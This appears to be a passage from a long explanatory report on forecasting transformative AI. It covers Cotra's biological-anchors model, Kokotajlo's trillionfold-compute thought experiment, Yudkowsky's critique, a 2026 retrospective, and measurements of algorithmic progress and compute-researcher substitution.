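Cotra's median for this case is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values instead of single figures.

She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to 32 years, a billionfold range. Long tasks don't always need long horizons. She noted that a game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned with a horizon of about two minutes because its excellent combat made up for mediocre strategy.

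If training mixes lessons of different lengths, the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the lessons last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, a difference that multiplies the compute needed by about 150,000.

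The other three anchors are:

- **Lifetime.** A brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 32 years. Cotra raised this to 10<sup>27</sup> because existing learning methods are less efficient than a child. She then raised it to 10<sup>28</sup>, reasoning that if much less were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model.
- **Genome.** The human genome contains about 750 million bytes. This anchor gives the model one parameter for each byte, with the computation of a brain and a horizon of years.
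- **Evolution.** This is the total for all animal brains since the first neurons, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Cotra was sceptical of the genome anchor. The mouse genome is about the same size as the human genome, so by the same reasoning a few million dollars should have been enough to train a model that could learn a new video game in an hour, but nobody had managed to do so.

#### Falling requirements

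Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce each requirement, but only up to a limit. Her assumptions appear in the table beside the medians and weights.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest possible fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
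| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | Above all the anchors | 10% | – | – |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought it 80% likely that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected developers to find ways to shorten training tasks, such as dividing a long task into parts.

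#### Falling prices and rising budgets

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and eventually level off. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

A rough version of her calculation for 2050 starts from 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2020. Thirty years of falling prices raise this 4,000-fold, to 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If the American economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion, 1% of it will be about $500 billion. The affordable run is therefore

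4 × 10<sup>20</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP

That is enough for the medium-horizon anchor once better algorithms have cut its requirement 150-fold, which takes 14 to 15 years if the requirement halves every two years.

In Epoch AI's summary of the full model, the probability that someone could afford the final training run for transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought other obstacles, such as a shortage of data, might delay transformative AI and cheaper routes might bring it forward, but expected these effects to roughly cancel out.

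*Forecasting transformative AI*, an explanation of the method for general readers, calls it the best available but contrasts it with climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked participants about hardware prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency, three of the model's other inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier questions, differed substantially from Cotra on all three, and using their figures changed the model's dates substantially.

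### A trillion times more compute

The weights on the anchors mostly express a view about how far existing methods could go. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* makes that view easier to examine by turning it into a concrete question. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer had become a trillion times faster, with memory to match. Researchers who in reality spent 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on AlphaStar or GPT-3 would have had 10<sup>35</sup>. He asked how likely it was that they would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020, and described five projects they might have tried:

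- **OmegaStar** is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to the size of a human brain, and trained on all 30,000 games in an online shop. It also learns to predict text and video. Kokotajlo hoped that so large a network would learn general skills instead of a separate strategy for each game.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10<sup>17</sup> parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. People build a library of small functions from it, such as checking a fact or dividing a question into parts, and combine them into a "bureaucracy" that can plan and act. Finally, 50,000 of these bureaucracies compete over 50,000 generations.
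- **Crystal Nights** repeats evolution in a simulated world, with the shortcuts described earlier.
- **Skunkworks** designs machines by simulating many variations and keeping the best. NASA had used this approach for spacecraft antennas, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventional pair. Kokotajlo imagined more detailed simulations that used a million times more compute, with 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations.
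- **Neuromorph** starts from a scan of a human brain and fills in the missing details at random. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at most, so the project can run 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations and select the most capable.

Kokotajlo's answer was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he had not allowed for other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution has its median near 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, which implies an answer of roughly 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that raising her answer from 50% to 80%, with the rest of her model unchanged, would make her median date about ten years earlier, around 2040.

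Having five projects may make success look more likely than it is. If each independently had a 50% chance of success, all five would fail only 3% of the time. But OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both depend on neural networks continuing to improve far beyond the sizes anyone had tested, and the other three all rely on selection among a vast number of candidates. If either assumption is wrong, several projects fail together. Kokotajlo later acknowledged this, and put the chance that the scaling laws would break down too soon at perhaps 20%.

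### Objections from readers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph on a smaller animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating it for a day, with 100 generations of 100 worms, would take

302 × 1.2 million FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

This would have cost about $3, yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a simulated worm as capable as a real one. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to imitate per neuron because evolution could adjust each of their 302 neurons individually. The human genome is far too small to specify every neuron in a human brain, so approximate wiring should be enough there. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the cost would be only $300. He expected Neuromorph to fail because it leaves so much unspecified, including how to connect the neurons and feed them information, that searching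 through all the possibilities would quickly use up the compute.

Shah's objection is persuasive against Neuromorph, which Kokotajlo thought the least likely of the five to work, but it doesn't apply directly to projects that enlarge a network people already know how to train.

An aerospace engineer raised a different problem with Skunkworks. In his work, the limit was often a lack of good measurements, for example of how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and a faster computer can't accurately simulate what nobody has measured. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but pointed out that existing simulations were already useful and that more detailed ones should be more useful.

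Another reader found a mistake in the arithmetic for Amp(GPT-7). Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, not the six Kokotajlo had allowed. But he had also counted each call as a single token. If a call averages 1,000 tokens, the competition between bureaucracies takes 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, 500 times the budget. The project could run a smaller competition, but even 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP is not enough for every brute-force idea.

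Another objection was that the computation would take too much energy. One reader calculated that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would take at least 2.8 times the world's annual electricity if each FLOP erases a million bits. This doesn't affect a thought experiment with magical computers, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the answer to forecast a date.

Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the brain's computing power, put the probability at 65% with a trillion times more compute and 25% with a million times more. Most respondents to an online poll beneath the article agreed with Kokotajlo. The poll is weak evidence, since readers chose whether to answer, and several people told Kokotajlo privately that they would give less than 80%.

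### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about advanced AI for two decades. He wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

In his view, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third. The brain supplies one data point on the computing power needed, but it is for a design that evolution found, and engineers will use a different one.

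Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argued that brains and AI systems also use computation very differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because people don't know the details.

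He was confident that a mind could need less computation than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take at most about 100 successive steps in half a second, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip can take a billion successive steps in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible, so some of the brain's work may take much less computation on a chip. This is a good argument that the brain uses more computation than a mind requires, but it doesn't establish how much less would be enough or how long it would take anyone to find the design.

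The essay also uses Moravec's record as evidence, and imagines him predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Several readers thought this unfair. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough by 2010 and cheap computers to match them by 2030, and he described robots that would surpass people within about fifty years.

#### The replies

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman defended forecasters' attention to hardware. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort on AI by only a few, so compute had probably contributed more to progress. Researchers with more compute can also test more ideas, so some progress that seems to come from software depends on hardware too.

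Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, answered that algorithms can improve even when human effort stays steady, because researchers keep adding to what is known. She asked whether any reasonable amount of computing power would let alpha-beta search match AlphaGo, or let a chatbot like the 1960s program Eliza compete with GPT-3.

Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, offered a way to reconcile the two positions. Every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which it improves very little. New algorithms appear as the old ones reach their limits, so progress follows compute fairly smoothly even though no single algorithm could have produced it. Kosoy pointed out that this doesn't justify Cotra's neural network anchors, which assume that the algorithms of 2020 would keep improving with more compute at brain size and beyond. Those algorithms might also reach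 their limits.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, compared hardware and software in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than 1,000-fold. Software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly use the extra computing power.

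Yudkowsky's energy analogy overstates the case against the neural network anchors. Researchers have measured how neural networks improve with compute, but no comparable law connects their ability to watts. Cotra's anchors use those measurements to estimate the number of training examples, and take only the size of the network from the brain. But the size matters a great deal, and the measurements came from models far smaller than a brain, so Yudkowsky's doubt about reasoning from biology to engineering remains reasonable.

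### How the inputs fared

By 2026, several of Cotra's inputs could be compared with actual outcomes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, describes her premises as impressively accurate but her median forecast as about twenty years too late. She had already moved that forecast to 2040 in 2022.

The retrospective draws on Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. It also draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the models' inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, though they ignored the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%, or a threefold improvement.

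Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to growth of 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold, or about 230 times as much as expected. Algorithms account for a factor of 65 in this gap and physical compute for a factor of 3.5.

Cotra had based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She chose a slower rate because researchers had worked directly on that narrow test, and she expected progress towards a transformative model to be less direct. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Even without her adjustment, the study's rate would have been too low. According to the retrospective, this is because algorithms improve faster on hard, new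 tasks than on old, easy ones.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gives the same year. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. After five years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, that is equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, already above the median for the lifetime anchor. If this effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in 2027 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP in late 2030.

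But the 2030 date requires algorithms to improve beyond Cotra's limit, in addition to a correction to the annual rate. By then they would have improved nearly 80,000-fold since 2020, and she allowed at most 1,000-fold for that anchor. If her limit were right, the run would need 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> actual FLOP, which developers would not reach until about 2034, even with compute still growing 3.6-fold a year.

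Many forecasters now expect AGI around 2030, and the retrospective treats the corrected model's agreement with them as a sign that the model works. But those forecasters have seen the same trends, so their agreement is not an independent test. Past data exist for the model's inputs, but not for its most important part, the amount of compute that would be enough for AGI.

To assess the horizons, the retrospective relies on the research organization METR, which measures how long a task takes a person and whether an AI system can complete it. Systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, so the retrospective concludes that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out. But METR's horizon measures what a finished system can do, while Cotra's measures how long a lesson must be in training. Language models learned mostly by predicting one token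 at a time and can now do tasks that take hours, which, if anything, supports her suggestion that skills from short lessons carry over to longer work.

#### The critics' record

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and noticed that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects the first criticism but accepts the second as the more important discovery. Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

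Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. According to the retrospective, none had appeared by 2026. Developers had begun to let models do much more computing while working on a problem, but the retrospective describes this as too small a change to count as the new approach he meant. He was more accurate in expecting AI before the 2050s, which he did because he thought that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. The largest error also concerned the growth of knowledge about algorithms, which he had called hard to quantify. Yet that growth was steady enough to measure, which favours Cotra's general method over his view that such forecasts are useless.

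### The dates without algorithmic progress

Most of these forecasts combine more compute with better algorithms. Suppose instead that algorithms stop improving and only compute grows. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as of September 2025. Reaching 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP from there requires 200 million times more compute, which takes about 12 years at fivefold annual growth.

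| Target | 5-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 1.35-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP (short-horizon anchor) | 6 years | 14 years | 33 years |
| 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP (Kokotajlo's question) | 12 years | 28 years | 64 years |
| 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP (evolution anchor) | 20 years | 48 years | 110 years |

Fivefold growth is close to the recent rate for language models and depends on rapidly rising budgets. The slowest rate is close to what Cotra expected from falling prices alone. At the three rates, compute would reach 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP in 2037, 2053 and 2089. Fast growth followed by slower growth is more realistic than any single rate, because budgets can't keep rising so fast for long. If compute grew fivefold a year until 2030 and 1.35-fold a year afterwards, it would reach 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP around 2067 and 10<sup>41</sup> in the 2110s.

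These are dates for reaching an amount of compute, whether or not that amount would be enough. Cotra estimates about an even chance that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020, and Kokotajlo estimates a 90% chance.

Better algorithms would shorten all the waits, especially the longest. If algorithmic efficiency continued to triple every year, the waits for the equivalent of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would fall from 12, 28 and 64 years to about 7, 11 and 14. Algorithms might not keep improving that fast while compute grew slowly, since researchers need compute to find and test improvements.

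## Whether computing power can replace better algorithms, 2020 to 2026

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that compute and better algorithms can replace each other at a fixed rate, however large the training run. Recent attempts to measure this rate suggest that it changes with scale, and that making up for an old algorithm takes relatively more compute as models improve.

### Measuring the compute saved

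To find out what an improvement is worth, researchers train models with the old and the new method and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss or test score. They call the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, the gain is threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the gain as a function *f* of compute:

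new method with *C* / *f*(*C*) FLOP = same performance as old method with *C* FLOP

If *f* is constant, the new method saves the same proportion at every scale. If *f* rises with *C*, the improvement is scale-dependent, and tests on small models understate how much the method will save on large ones.

Developers rarely retrain old models for such comparisons, so estimates of the overall rate of progress mostly use existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two approaches. The first is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There are often only a few such models, and some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The second is to fit a formula relating performance to compute and date, using all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the result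 depends on the formula being right.

### Estimates from 2013 to 2026

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace studied chess, Go, factoring and several other problems, and concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The first well-known estimate for neural networks came from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. A later study, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses, put the rate for computer vision at 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude).

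The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses a formula fitted to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months (95% interval about 5 to 14 months), for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did. Two estimates made by other methods are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

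The formula assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. Companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the formula can't easily separate the two effects. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from method. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

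capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute when the method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differed in size but shared a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

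e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

This result is very sensitive to *k*. The first two generations of Llama give fivefold and fourfold progress a year, while the third gives twentyfold. With the uncertainty for each generation included, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that *k* never changes, because they had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

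A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported much faster progress. It fitted lines to the 2023 to 2025 models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The weighted average of the lines was a 60-fold improvement a year, and the median was 16-fold. These figures describe how quickly a developer can reach a level that others have already reached, which may be much easier than getting there first.

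Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates of algorithmic progress ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. On a much narrower measure, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed each year | Range |
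|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the next year |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
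| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | – |

The higher figures don't necessarily mean that progress has sped up. The lowest two measure progress on a fixed target that is old and fairly easy, while the higher ones include newer skills and training done after pre-training. All the figures for language models may also include gains from better data.

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have grown almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI found this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. It suggested two explanations: developers had greatly improved their training data, and a few changes in method had become more valuable as compute grew.

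### Two changes behind most of the gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested the second explanation. The researchers began with ablation experiments, changing one part of a small language model at a time and measuring the effect on the compute it needed. The model was a transformer, a kind of network introduced in 2017 that can relate each word directly to every earlier one. The parts they changed included the functions inside the network, the way it represents word order, and the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than half.

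The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. Including published estimates for better data and other improvements the researchers hadn't tested raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

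They then compared networks at different scales. The older kind, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They also trained an early-style transformer without the main improvements made after 2017. After subtracting 1.9 for the unpredictability of the text, they fitted these formulas:

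- Modern transformer: loss = 86.2 / *C*<sup>0.093</sup>
- Early transformer: loss = 74.9 / *C*<sup>0.089</sup>
- LSTM: loss = 39.7 / *C*<sup>0.067</sup>

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 on this scale, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

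The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's advice, which favoured larger models, to Hoffmann's, which was to increase model size and data in equal proportion. This correction saved compute without any change to the network. By the study's formula, following Kaplan's advice required about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.4 times at 10<sup>22</sup> and 18 times at 10<sup>24</sup>.

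The researchers extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM was

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (model and data size) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would provide.

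#### How far the result extends

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly strong, but the total is very uncertain. The experiments used roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to 36,000-fold if the curves stay fixed to the results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2 million-fold if they don't.

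The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. People spent years learning to train large transformers, and the same effort might have given LSTMs a better exponent. The researchers also didn't test improvements in data, which could account for some of the gap between their total and 22,000-fold.

In another respect, the study may understate how much depends on scale. It assumes that mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, reduce compute twofold at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger savings, one sevenfold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other twentyfold at 10<sup>20</sup>. Although these estimates differ, the saving grew with compute in both studies.

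*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an earlier review, supports the general pattern. It describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5. By comparison, the transformer reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models.

If most gains depend on scale, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in compute. If developers had stopped inventing after the mixture-of-experts transformer and only trained it on more compute, its efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the study assumes a constant twofold saving over that model.

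### The rising cost of a weak algorithm

A small difference in exponents becomes very expensive over a large range. Suppose that error falls with compute to the power 0.05 under a strong method and 0.04 under a weak one. (These exponents are illustrative, not measurements.) With a million times more compute, the strong method cuts its error by a factor of

1,000,000<sup>0.05</sup> ≈ 2

For the weak method to halve its error too, its compute must grow by a factor *x* such that *x*<sup>0.04</sup> equals the same number. That gives

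*x* = 1,000,000<sup>0.05 / 0.04</sup> = 10<sup>7.5</sup> ≈ 32 million

Each time the error halves, the weak method's compute requirement therefore grows 32-fold relative to the better method's.

| Error compared with the start | Growth in compute, strong method | Growth in compute, weak method | Extra wait at fourfold a year | Extra wait at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 10<sup>6</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2.5 years | 8.5 years |
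| One quarter | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 years | 17 years |
| One eighth | 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7.5 years | 26 years |

Like insertion sort, the weak method has an inefficiency that grows, but less than exponentially. The measured exponents for the LSTM and the transformer differ more than the illustrative ones. Each time a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's would have to increase about 24-fold to keep up.

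Even this calculation assumes that the weak method keeps improving. If its error levels off, no amount of compute will let it match the strong one, and the compute-equivalent gain is infinite.

Some improvements may instead become unnecessary with enough compute. Developers usually filter poor text out of their training data, which helps when compute is scarce. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that this benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best to filter nothing.

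### Keeping up with less compute

Some developers have stayed close to the leaders with much less compute, which suggests that good algorithms can make up for a shortage of it. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. American export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

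Josephson credits DeepSeek-V3's compute savings to better algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts design and arithmetic with fewer digits, but notes that the most important of them work best at large scale. V3 had 671 billion parameters, so its developers saved compute on a very large model but didn't show that a small one would be enough.

Final training runs are also a poor measure of the total compute used to develop a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. The split appears to be similar at Chinese companies.

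Distillation makes the comparison even harder. A developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In an early example, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. Training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so the apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the teacher.

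A company that distils a rival's model can therefore come close to its performance cheaply without being able to reach that level first. Outsiders seldom know how much of a given model's performance comes from distillation. Distillation probably doesn't explain all the measured progress, because Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled and still found a sixfold annual gain.

Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Better methods and data can replace a lot of compute, at least for reaching abilities that larger models have already shown.

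### Spending compute on the search for algorithms

A developer with a weak algorithm and plenty of compute could use the compute to search for a better one. Levin's search does this blindly. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google guided the search with a genetic algorithm, which started from empty programs and tested each random change on small image-recognition tasks. The search rediscovered a simple neural network and the standard way of training one, and then rediscovered several refinements.

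This was an impressive demonstration that selection can assemble a learning algorithm from basic arithmetic. The search was practical because a computer can quickly test a program on such small tasks. Testing each random change on a large language model would take far more compute, and small tests may not reveal the improvements that matter most at scale.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, replaces random changes with suggestions from a language model and keeps those that do well in automatic tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time to train a language model by 1%. When compute grows fourfold a year, a 1% saving equals less than three days of that growth. AlphaEvolve also starts with far more knowledge than AutoML-Zero did, since its language model learned from human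 writing.

#### Reports from the laboratories

AI companies report much larger effects on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures:

- Technical workers who answered a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models.
- The code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
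- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures directly measures how much algorithms improved. People may misjudge their own productivity, more code may not mean more progress, and the last figure measures what OpenAI spent rather than what it gained. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a more modest sign of change. Over a year, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software added very high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8%.

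METR has also tested AI agents directly on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same task estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, paying for more inference compute can't yet replace the people who find the harder improvements.

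More compute can still make discoveries easier for people. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. At 2026 scale, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, so a researcher who stumbled on the idea would easily see its value. In a small experiment, the same flaws might have hidden the advantage.

### Compute and researchers as substitutes

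Automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu asked whether a shortage of chips would stop them, or whether more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. In their model, progress depends on research effort, which combines compute for experiments with the work of people or AI systems. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It describes how much companies change their mix of the two when prices change:

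change in log(compute per researcher) = σ × change in log(wage / price of compute)

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company will use six times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2.58, and the same amount when σ is 0. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep increasing its research effort by adding only one of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer eventually limits the effort.

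Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers appeared to be strong substitutes. Because an idea for a large model may need to be tested on a model of nearly the same size, they also measured compute by the number of such experiments it allowed. σ was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that the two are almost perfect complements.

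An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a laboratory responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much. The ratio of compute to researchers has risen 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative price, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest models have also grown 100-fold. An experiment near that size now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

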